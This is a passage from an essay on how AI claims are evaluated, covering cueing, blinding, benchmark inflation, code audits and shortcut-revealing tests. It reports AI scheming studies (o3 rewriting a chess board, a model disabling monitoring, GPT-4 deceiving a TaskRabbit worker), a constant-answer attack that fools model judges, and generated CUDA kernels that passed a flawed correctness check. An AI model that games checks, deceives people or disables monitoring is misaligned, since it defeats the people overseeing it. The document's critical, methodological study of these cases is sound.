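Blinding is difficult when the evaluator has to interact with the subject to get any behaviour. Psychologists who taught sign language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s had this problem. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe, who learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Herbert Terrace of Columbia University started a similar project with a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), Terrace at first hoped that Nim would interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa.

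Terrace changed his mind when he went through the video recordings. Nim's teachers had been prompting him without realising it, often by making a suitable sign just before he did. Notes of Nim's signs alone would have missed this, but the recordings also showed the teachers. Terrace also asked whether Nim needed grammar to sign as he did. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you" in no particular order, as you would expect from an animal that had learned to keep signing until it was given the orange. Terrace published his conclusion in 1979, and funding for the whole field soon dried up.

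The Gardners did not accept that Nim's failure settled the matter for Washoe. They objected to the way Terrace's project had taught him, in drills and with a long succession of teachers. They had also tested Washoe's vocabulary blind, using an observer who could see her signs but not the picture she was naming, and she had done well. So the evidence that apes can learn names for things is better than the evidence that they can make sentences. Summerfield and colleagues overlook this when they describe the field as having few safeguards against bias. (They also get Hans's cue wrong. They write that his trainer signalled with a breath, but Pfungst had tested breathing and found that it made no difference.)

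Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, use the episode to criticise research on whether AI models "scheme", meaning covertly and strategically pursue goals their makers do not want. They argue that it relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, does not say what would count as scheming, and describes models in terms that presuppose intentions. The people who study scheming are mostly worried about AI, whereas the ape researchers were hopeful, but worry can also lead observers to over-interpret what they see.

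Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a famous story in which GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to be blind. They point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the web browsing for the model. Another example is a study of models playing chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, which they accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

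Summerfield and colleagues are most persuasive about control conditions. In several experiments, researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs", then let it discover that its developers wanted something else, and counted it as scheming if it stuck to the first goal. The instruction may have served as a cue, like von Osten's leaning forward. Summerfield and colleagues suggest running the same conflict with a harmless story. If a model is told to recommend one dessert and wavers just as much when it learns that another is better, the wavering is little evidence of a desire to escape control.

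That test would bear more on a model's motives than on its abilities. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability (being able to do something) from propensity (tending to do it). One well-documented case of a model disabling a monitoring system after being told to pursue a goal at all costs is enough to show that it can disable the system, whatever its reasons. A claim about what models tend to do requires rates and controls, and the criticism of such claims holds for many of the studies available in mid-2025. Summerfield and colleagues do not conclude that models cannot scheme, and their argument does not cover models tested since then.

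AI researchers also have an advantage over Terrace, because the text they send to a model can be a complete record of the cues they gave. Anyone who has that text can change a sentence and rerun the experiment. This only works if researchers publish the text, but nobody published the prompts or the full transcript for the TaskRabbit story.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

The largest blind test of AI models is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that opened in 2023. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players who have not all met. If two models have scores A and B, the expected chance that the first wins is

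P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

so that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52 per cent.

Voters can see the style of an answer even though the models' names are hidden. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In its announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Meta credited "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417, which put it second on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this was not the version that people could download. The Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. The Arena then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

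The Arena's organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. But Meta had used the word "experimental" in both the announcement and the model's name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions.

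Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported. LeCun was in a position to hear about this, though he did not run the group that built Llama 4 and was leaving to start his own company. The score was genuine, since voters did prefer the customised model, but Meta used it to advertise a different model. Meta's announcement mentioned the customised version, so the people who wrote it must have known there were two models, which makes the case look more like salesmanship than honest error.

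### Private tests of many variants

Llama 4 also features in a broader complaint about the Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to the release. The Arena let companies test unreleased models under false names and publish only the score of the one they chose. As with Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet, the best of several scores will on average be too high, though here the organisers allowed the practice:

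E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

where β̂ₖ is the measured score of variant k and N is the number of variants.

The two sides disagreed mainly about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and gave two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena's organisers objected that the result depended entirely on the spread of scores that Singh and colleagues had assumed for the variants. The organisers' own simulation, based on real votes, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink further as new votes came in.

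Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. But each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so two scores for one model would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. With 27 identical entries, the highest score would be roughly 20 points too high by chance, enough to gain several places but far less than 100 points.

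The organisers are therefore probably right that luck alone has a modest effect. They also argue that if one variant really is better, a benchmark should help its maker find it. This is less convincing, because a variant can win more votes without being better at much else. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from the Arena. When Arena data made up 70 per cent of the mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatically marked test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. The organisers replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and no human voters, so the gain does not show what would happen on the Arena itself. That is fair, although Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard and Arena rankings correlate very closely.

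Singh and colleagues also questioned the fairness of this testing, saying that only some companies knew they could test many variants. Several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena. They saw no variants from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. The Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and it promised to state this explicitly. It also said that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the Arena would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

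The new votes would largely remove the effect of luck, but readers still would not know how the other variants scored. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every result, and Willison complained that the Arena had not addressed this point in its first reply.

### Answers that influence the judge

In 2024 the Arena tried to separate style from substance by introducing "style control", which estimates how much length and formatting (headings, lists, bold type) affect votes and then adjusts the scores. This only works for features that someone has thought to measure, and flattery and false confidence are much harder to count than bold type.

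Automatic judges have the same weakness and some of their own. Many developers use a language model to mark answers because it is cheaper and faster than asking people. In 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed that a "model" that ignored the question and always gave the same answer could beat real models on three popular benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0 it won 86.5 per cent of comparisons, even after the benchmark's correction for length. The constant answer imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which made the judge mix up the answers it was comparing. Hiding which system had written each answer did not prevent this.

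This deliberate attack shows that a high score from an automatic judge need not reflect any ability, though it does not show that any developer's score was wrong. Zheng and colleagues tried rewording the judge's instructions and filtering out odd-looking text, but neither was enough. Arena-Hard's second version, released in 2025, has new questions, newer judges and a correction for style. Those changes address stale questions and showy formatting more than text designed to confuse the judge. Running the constant answer as a baseline would check for the attack directly.

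Blinding also does not prevent leakage. If von Osten had taught Hans the answers to Pfungst's questions in advance, Hans would have passed without any cue. Yu and colleagues guarded against this separately by having a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its rules for meningitis choose the ten patients, so that the team could not favour cases the program already handled well.

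## Reading the code and rerunning the program

A blind test needs only a program's answers. Someone usually has to read the code or rerun it to find out how the program produced those answers, or whether the script that marked them was sound. Early AI researchers seldom let outsiders do either. They published a description of a program, and readers had to trust that the program matched it.

### AM

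In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University, wrote a program that appeared to do elementary research in mathematics. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) reported that the program started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets and equality, and was given nothing about numbers or proof. From these concepts it arrived at natural numbers, multiplication, factors and primes. It also conjectured, but could not prove, that every number breaks down into primes in only one way.

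AM stored each concept as a form with about 25 slots, such as its definition, examples, generalisations and estimated worth. Most slots started empty, and the program's whole job was to fill them. An agenda listed tasks, such as finding examples of equal sets, with reasons for doing each one. AM took the task with the best reasons and applied whichever of its roughly 250 heuristics (rules of thumb) were relevant. A heuristic could fill a slot, create a new concept or add tasks to the agenda. AM then picked the next task.

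One of AM's heuristics was to look at the inputs that give extreme results, for any function whose results can be ordered. For example, if a function lists each number's divisors and the lists are ordered by length, the numbers with very short lists are the primes. AM also proposed looking at numbers with unusually many divisors, which Lenat found interesting enough to investigate himself.

Lenat was careful about some of his claims. By "new" concepts he usually meant new to AM, and he acknowledged that the program had found no new mathematics purely on its own. His larger claim was that AM succeeded because of its heuristics, a few hundred of which seemed to be enough to guide the invention of worthwhile concepts. That was hard to check because AM had no test to pass. In the chapter *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat called judging the program a very hard task, since it had no goal.

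Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) tried to determine from the thesis how AM worked. In a paper also titled *AM*, they concluded that its techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance", and that such programs make a poor foundation for further research. They could not tell, for example, where AM kept the heuristics that suggested new tasks, or when it ran them. Some heuristics began with a condition like "after trying to…", but it was unclear how AM kept track of what it had already tried. The thesis also mentioned that rules were blended together in the code, which did not fit the description of AM as a simple loop choosing among separate rules.

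Lenat drafted a reply in October 1982, before the critique was published. He explained that AM kept the suggestion rules in one long list and ran them all whenever the best task on the agenda did not look promising enough. It ran the rules for a task twice, in order, and kept a detailed record of what they had done. He also revealed that what he had printed as three rules was often one block of code, so AM had about 150 rules instead of 243, and some were very big. He maintained that the control loop was as he had described it and that only the rules were complicated. That may be literally true, but readers learn little about how AM worked from a simple loop if the real decisions happen inside large rules.

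Lenat argued that his thesis could not have been too sloppy, because Ritchie and Hanna had guessed many of the right answers. But only he could confirm their guesses. He strongly agreed with their moral about how researchers should report such work, though he wished they had picked somebody else's program. Most importantly, he admitted that the low-level code described in some passages they had found obscure was central to why AM worked, because much of AM's power came from writing and testing tiny programs in Lisp, the language he had used.

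### Lisp and EURISKO

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983) took up this point. The journal version, published in 1984, starts on the page after Ritchie and Hanna's critique ends. AM represented concepts as short pieces of Lisp and made new ones by editing old ones. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small edit to a useful mathematical definition often produces another useful one.

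The idea of number is a good example. A Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal as follows:

1. If both lists are empty, answer yes.
2. If only one is empty, answer no.
3. Otherwise, check that their first items are equal, remove those items and start again.

If you delete the check in step 3, the program only tests whether both lists run out at the same time, meaning they have the same length. AM found very few examples of equal sets, so it loosened the definition this way and got "has the same length as", a forerunner of number. The change takes one deletion in Lisp, though it looks like a leap of imagination.

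The evidence for this explanation came from Lenat's attempt to extend AM. He had assumed that the program could discover new heuristics the same way it had discovered mathematical concepts. But he reported in *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) that the same kinds of edit almost always made useful heuristics useless or worse. This was close to a controlled experiment, since the subject changed while the method stayed much the same. An earlier test in the thesis, in which AM did almost as well in plane geometry, could not have shown the problem because geometry is also mathematics.

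Lenat designed his next program, EURISKO, to split each heuristic into dozens of small slots, so that a small edit would tend to produce something meaningful, as had happened by luck in AM. He applied EURISKO to eight areas, including chip design and a war game called Traveller, in which its fleets won national competitions two years in a row. Lenat had reviewed its runs and removed heuristics he disliked, and he credited the wins about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO. He also reported that the program introduced bugs whenever it modified its own control code.

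Ken Haase of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) learned more by partly rebuilding both programs. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) showed that AM got from lists to numbers through a single heuristic, which replaced every item in a list with the same token, T, so that a list of three items became T, T, T. AM called the resulting class "BAGS-OF-Ts". Lenat named it "Numbers", a real instance of what McDermott had warned about in program names. Haase allowed that this complaint about naming might be merely philosophical. He thought the dead end that followed mattered more. The heuristic recognised only a few relations fixed in advance and could not work on its own products, so AM used it only once.

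AM meets the conditions for an honest overclaim fairly well. Lenat printed his heuristics and later published the explanation that undercut his original account. Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out what caused its successes and failures. This is a little harsh, since Lenat did find one major cause.

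After Lenat died in 2023, enthusiasts found source code for AM, and apparently EURISKO, in public archives, according to *Found*, a thread on a retrocomputing forum. Readers can now compare the thesis with the program, which Ritchie and Hanna could not do. No systematic comparison seems to have appeared yet, so the best evidence about the code is still what Lenat wrote about it.

### Sorting texts with gzip

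By the 2020s many researchers released their code along with their papers, and outsiders could find faults in days. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, proposed sorting texts by topic with gzip, an ordinary program for shrinking files. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, gzip works by removing repetition. If two texts have a lot in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. The distance between texts x and y is

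d = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed length and xy is the two texts joined together. Suppose x and y compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 150, the distance is 50 ÷ 120, or 0.42. If they share almost nothing and the joined text takes 215, it is 0.96.

The method labels a new text by finding the k nearest texts with known labels and taking their most common label. It needs no training. Jiang and colleagues reported that it was competitive with neural networks on six of seven standard datasets. They also reported that on five others, several of them in languages such as Swahili and Kinyarwanda, it outperformed every method they compared it with, including BERT, a widely used language model from Google.

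Ken Schutte, a programmer, read the code in July 2023 and found that the scoring favoured gzip. Jiang and colleagues had set k, the number of neighbours, to 2, so the vote was tied whenever the two neighbours had different labels. A tie can be settled fairly, for example by choosing at random or by trusting the nearer neighbour, which is the same as setting k to 1. The code had an option to break ties at random, but Sinai (2023) reimplemented the method and found that the reported results did not use it. Instead, the scoring counted an answer as right if either label was right. This gave gzip's top-two accuracy, while the rival methods had only one guess each.

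Suppose there are 100 test texts. For 70 of them, the two neighbours have the same label, and that label is correct in 60 cases. For the other 30, the labels differ, and one of the two is correct in 24 cases.

| How the script treats a tie | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Either label counts | 60 + 24 = 84 |
| A coin decides | 60 + 12 = 72, on average |

A rival that got 78 right with one guess per text would appear less accurate than gzip even though it was more accurate. The distortion can be even larger. If two labels are equally common and two neighbours are chosen at random, at least one neighbour will have the right label 75 per cent of the time, so a method with no ability would score 75 per cent instead of 50.

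Readers of the paper could hardly have discovered this fault. Ericsson's *Low-Resource Text Classification* (2023) reprints the paper's short code listing, which takes an ordinary majority vote. The only clue was the unusual choice of k. The fault was easy to miss even in the full code because, as Sinai points out, the same loop made the predictions and scored them.

Schutte raised further problems in a second post, and the paper's lead author answered him on the project's web page. Users also found that one Filipino dataset had the same texts for testing and training, presumably because of a bug in the software that loaded them. Raschka calls the inflation slight. Ericsson considers the results incorrect but still admires a method that needs no training or special hardware. Such a baseline is useful even if it does not beat BERT.

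### GPT-4 and the MIT curriculum

In June 2023 a paper by 15 authors, several of them MIT professors, seemed to show that GPT-4 could complete MIT's courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. For *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) collected 4,550 questions and solutions. They concluded, as quoted by Wccftech, that GPT-4 with suitable prompts "achieves a perfect solve rate" on a test set without image questions.

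Three final-year MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, came across the paper on the morning of 16 June. They write in *What follows is a critical analysis* that they doubted the method within an hour and the data within two. Some questions were incomplete and could not be answered. This alone showed that something was wrong with the marking, because an honest marker could not have given the test a perfect score.

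Reading on, they found two ways that answers reached the model. The first was few-shot prompting, which means showing a model solved examples before asking it a question. Zhang and colleagues chose examples similar to the question, and some were so similar that they gave away the answer. The second was the grading. GPT-4 marked its own answers against the official solutions, and if it marked one wrong, the program tried another prompt. On a question with four options, someone who was guessing could get the right answer within four attempts this way, by ruling out one option each time.

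The students then began to rerun the test, giving GPT-4 one attempt per question without the elaborate prompts, and had people mark the answers. By the time of their update they had graded 96 questions, about a third of the set, and found roughly 58 per cent correct and 32 per cent incorrect. The rest were invalid or mostly correct. With so few questions the margin of error is about ten points either way, and the students warned that they had not finished checking the grades. The result suggests that the prompts and the marking accounted for a large part of the original perfect score, but 58 per cent is not a corrected version of that score because the rerun left out the prompts as well as changing the marking.

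On 24 June three of the professors who co-wrote the paper issued a public statement about it, and the paper was withdrawn from the preprint server because the team lacked permission to release the data. This was separate from the problems the students had found. According to the students, the authors had said that they manually checked the dataset. Releasing the dataset is good evidence that they believed their result, but outsiders found its flaws in two hours of reading, so the authors cannot have checked very well. The students held the supervisors responsible because several of the authors were undergraduates.

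### The CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built a system that exploited a fault in the company's checking script. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described the system, which used language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, into CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. The system then produced many variants and kept the fastest. Across 250 tasks, the median kernel was 1.34 times as fast as PyTorch's own code. For two operations, the company reported speed-ups of up to 381 and 147 times. It released about 30,000 kernels in what it called a verified dataset.

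A user of the social network X called main_horse tested some of the kernels and could not confirm the gains. By 22 February 2025, within days of the announcement, Sakana had thanked the user and admitted the fault in an update, preserved on a web page titled *AI CUDA Engineer*. A flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had allowed some kernels to avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compared the result to a system marking its own homework. A kernel can avoid such a check if, for example, the script runs the original program first and leaves the right answer in memory. A kernel that does no work can then return whatever is in that memory, and the answers will match.

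Searching for the fastest kernel made the flaw much more damaging. Suppose one kernel in a thousand passes the check without doing its job. Among 30,000 kernels, there would be about 30 of these, too few to change the median much. But kernels that skip the work are extremely fast, so those 30 would rank near the top and account for most of the headline results. Choosing the best of many leaderboard submissions inflates scores in a similar way, by favoring lucky results.

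Sakana's researchers followed up in September with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), which introduces a stricter benchmark than KernelBench, the public one they had used. The paper gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, so at least some of the loopholes were in a test that other developers also relied on.

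Researchers still use the released kernels, with precautions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a newer system with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, it uses Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel, after excluding any that appeared to game the test or merely call PyTorch. The researchers did not run the kernels, so the comparison still depends on Sakana's own timings.

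### What text, code and data can each reveal

| Claim | From the text | From the code | From the data or a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Some rules were too vague to rebuild | Several printed rules were one piece of code | The same edits failed on heuristics |
| gzip | k = 2 was an odd choice | Either label counted as right | One test set repeated the training set |
| MIT coursework | A perfect score was suspicious | The program retried answers marked wrong | Some questions had no possible answer |
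| CUDA Engineer | Some speed-ups looked too large | The correctness check had a hole | Kernels passed the check without earning it |

In these cases, careful readers found reason for suspicion in the text, but they needed more than the text to identify the fault. Ritchie and Hanna, who got furthest with text alone, identified the obscure part of AM that mattered most but could not tell what it did.

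A reader can establish what a program computes by reading the right part of its code. Running the code is no substitute, because anyone who had downloaded the gzip code and run it unchanged would have got the same inflated scores and might have announced a successful replication. Rewriting a program from its published description takes longer, but the programmer has to decide every detail, such as how to handle a tie, and then ask why the original gives a different result.

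Some faults, such as contamination, are only in the data, so access to the code without the data leaves a lot unchecked. This is one reason a dispute about chip design has lasted for years.

### Google's chip-placement paper

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature* by a team mostly at Google, presented a method for placing a computer chip's macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory. Their positions affect the chip's speed, power use and wiring length. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The paper reported that in under six hours the method produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all key measures. It also reported that the method beat RePlAce, an academic program, and simulated annealing, an old technique that makes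 random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

The program, later named AlphaChip, is rewarded for reducing an estimate of a layout's quality:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

The true quality only becomes known after other software has placed the remaining parts and routed the wires.

Google released code in January 2022 but kept most of the paper's chip designs private. Those designs were parts of its own processors, called TPUs. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt two missing pieces of the code and ran the method on other designs. They reported in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) that neither the data nor the code was fully available. In their tests, simulated annealing and human designers generally did better than Google's method.

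Igor Markov, a specialist in chip design, criticized the *Nature* paper more broadly in *The False Dawn* (2023) and in a later version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He objected that the paper gave results for only five TPU blocks, did not count pre-training (practice on other chips) in its six hours, and claimed better timing although its cost formula does not measure timing. He relied on Cheng and colleagues' results and on an unpublished study by a second team at Google.

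Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng and colleagues had not run the method as published. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work for *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a peer-reviewed paper finished in late 2025.

| Goldie and colleagues' objection | What Cheng and colleagues did next |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used Google's released pre-trained model, and also trained their own |
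| 26 processes collecting experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16 | Used 256 processes and still 8 graphics processors, citing Google's advice that this was enough |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the suggested number of rounds, to 400 |
| Chip technology was too old | Added designs in 7-nanometre technology, including Google's one public example |
| Circuit files not shared | Published test designs and scripts, though one manufacturer's technology remains confidential |

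The new results still favour the critics, but less uniformly than the critics' summary suggests. Annealing beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on estimated cost in six of nine combinations of design and technology, and on final wire length in seven. By Cheng and colleagues' count, AlphaChip did better on total timing violations in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five cases out of six. AlphaChip also needed far more computing than annealing, taking 21,507 processor-hours on one design compared with 896, if a graphics processor counts as ten ordinary ones.

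Cheng and colleagues appear to have run AlphaChip competently, since they got a cost of 0.761 on Google's public example, better than the 0.787 in Google's own files. Annealing got 0.750, but repeated runs on a similar design often differ by about 0.01, so that result alone would not show much. They also spent a lot of effort improving their annealing program while running AlphaChip mostly on its default settings. However, their older version of the annealing program had already beaten the pre-trained AlphaChip on cost in two of the three designs where they compared them.

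Goldie and colleagues were right about some things. Pre-training made little difference to speed on a small design, but without it AlphaChip failed to learn at all on the largest one. The 2023 study had found that giving AlphaChip layout information from another tool beforehand reduced wire length by up to 10 per cent. Goldie and colleagues called that experiment contrived, and when Cheng and colleagues repeated it with newer code and a different version of the design, they found no such benefit.

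Each side says the other's results cannot be reproduced. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025. They also found that the released code differs from the article. For example, the article describes linking components according to the number of storage elements between them, but the code uses only direct connections. Goldie and colleagues answer that a separate team at Google replicated the results before the code was released. They say they asked Cheng and colleagues more than ten times for the circuit files behind the 2023 tests and never received them. They also say they could not reproduce the figures in the unpublished Google study, which an internal committee had judged unsupported by the study's own experiments.

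Goldie and colleagues' best evidence is that Google uses the method. They count 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. In a blind comparison in 2020, Google's engineers preferred AlphaChip's layouts to those of two commercial programs, by 13 to 4 and 15 to 1, with some ties. Google says licences forbid it to publish comparisons with those products. The use of these layouts in expensive chips is considerable evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show that well-tuned annealing would have done worse on the same blocks.

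*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 and investigated. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors. Goldie and colleagues say an editor had told them that little needed correcting. Markov says the addendum mostly repeats earlier arguments. He also says that the pre-trained model released around the same time came without its training data, so nobody can rule out that Google had trained it on the test designs, but he offers no evidence that Google did so.

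Both sides have interests at stake. Goldie and colleagues were defending their own paper. Kahng had helped write RePlAce, one of the programs Google said it had beaten. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and had co-written the unpublished Google study, which Goldie and colleagues say he did not disclose. He also cites fraud allegations made by a former Google employee who sued the company. Goldie and colleagues deny fraud and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the employee admitted he had no evidence for his suspicion.

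The case is not an established overclaim, because nobody has traced the published TPU results to a specific fault. The most plausible one is a weak annealing baseline. The critics have good evidence that AlphaChip is no better than annealing on most of the public designs they tried, and that it gives worse results for the amount of computing it uses. Checking whether the same was true of the five blocks in the *Nature* paper requires files that only Google has. Google could let outsiders check by releasing one of those blocks, now several generations old, together with the annealing code it used in 2021.

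## Testing with part of the input removed or altered

Outsiders can learn a lot about a system without its code by changing its input. They can remove the information anyone would need to answer the questions. If the system still scores well, at least part of its score comes from something other than the capability. They can also alter a detail and check that the answers change when, and only when, they should. The imaginary X-ray classifier that relied on the letter in the corner would still find pneumonia with the lungs blacked out, and it would label a healthy patient sick if someone pasted the letter onto the film.

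### Answering without the premise

In natural language inference, a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true ("entailment"), makes it false ("contradiction") or leaves the matter open ("neutral"). *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) cites the researcher Yoav Goldberg's view that solving the task perfectly would take human-level understanding of language. By then the best system was right 89 per cent of the time on SNLI, a Stanford collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs.

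Crowd workers, people paid for small online tasks, wrote the hypotheses in SNLI. Each worker saw a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", a worker wrote:

| Hypothesis | Label | Giveaway |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Entailment | "At least" makes the caption vaguer |
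| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Neutral | A motive that no photo could show |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Contradiction | "Not" |

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that workers' writing habits throughout the collection let a reader guess all three labels without seeing the caption. Workers made true sentences by replacing "dog" with "animal", and false ones by saying that somebody was asleep. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors" and had puppies running "to catch a stick".

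Poliak and colleagues measured how much a single word w gives away about a label l as

p(l | w) = count(w, l) ÷ count(w)

In an invented example, if 95 of the 100 hypotheses containing "nobody" had the label "contradiction", the value would be 0.95, and a system could be right nearly every time the word appeared by answering "contradiction". Few words are both common and that predictive, so a system has to learn which labels go with many different words.

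To see how far such habits could take a system, both teams trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple off-the-shelf program and got 67.0 per cent on SNLI. Poliak and colleagues used a neural network on ten datasets and beat the majority baseline, which gives every pair the most common label, on six of them. Four of the ten show the range:

| Dataset | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Best published system using both sentences |
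|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI, a more varied successor | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR, generated from an older dataset | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| SICK, written by rules and labelled by people | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |

On SPR, a system tested without the premise did better than any published system that used it. The result for SICK does not rule out shortcuts in that dataset, however. Gururangan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the number of words the two sentences share helped to predict SICK's labels, and a test that uses only one of the sentences cannot detect that overlap.

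A premise-blind score shows that shortcuts were available, but not whether the leading systems used them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test into questions their premise-blind classifier got right and questions it got wrong. The best system they retrained scored 93.4 per cent on the first group and 72.7 per cent on the second. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress, which seems right. But the 72.7 per cent is also evidence that the system made real use of the premise, because the giveaway words in the second group point to a wrong answer and a system that relied on them alone would have got almost nothing right.

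The people who built SNLI accepted the criticism. Samuel Bowman, first author on the paper that introduced it, was one of Gururangan's co-authors.

### BERT and the word "not"

Niven and Kao (2019) obtained a surprising score and then explained it away themselves. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* tested BERT, the Google language model that gzip had supposedly beaten, on a task about arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two possible unstated assumptions, and the system must choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

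BERT's best run out of 20 got 77 per cent right, three points below the average for people without training, and its median run got 71 per cent. In an earlier contest, only one entry had scored above 60 per cent. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the items require knowledge about the world that nobody had given BERT for the task. They removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the two assumptions, and BERT's best run still got 71 per cent.

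One of the cues was the word "not". In 64 per cent of all items it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and in 61 per cent of those items that assumption was the right one. Choosing it whenever possible and guessing otherwise would give

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.57

or 57 per cent. That is a modest gain, and in the test items alone "not" was hardly better than a coin toss. BERT must have picked up other cues as well, such as "is", "do" and "are".

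Niven and Kao then balanced the cues by adding a second copy of every test item with the claim reversed, so that the other assumption became correct. For example, if the claim is now that Google is a harmful monopoly even though people can choose not to use it, the missing assumption is that all other search engines redirect to Google. A system that uses only the assumptions will choose the same one both times and be right once. On the balanced test, BERT's best run fell from 77 to 53 per cent, and its average was 50 per cent.

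"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is a fair description of BERT after training on the task's 1,210 original examples. But those examples rewarded the use of spurious statistical cues, so the result does not show what BERT could have learned from examples without them.

The task's creators had nearly found the problem. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), they added reversed copies of items to the training data but not to the test data, and their own models' accuracy fell to chance. They took this to mean that nobody could solve the task "by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". Reversing the test items as well would have shown them that a system could solve much of the task that way.

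### HANS, and whether the altered test is just harder

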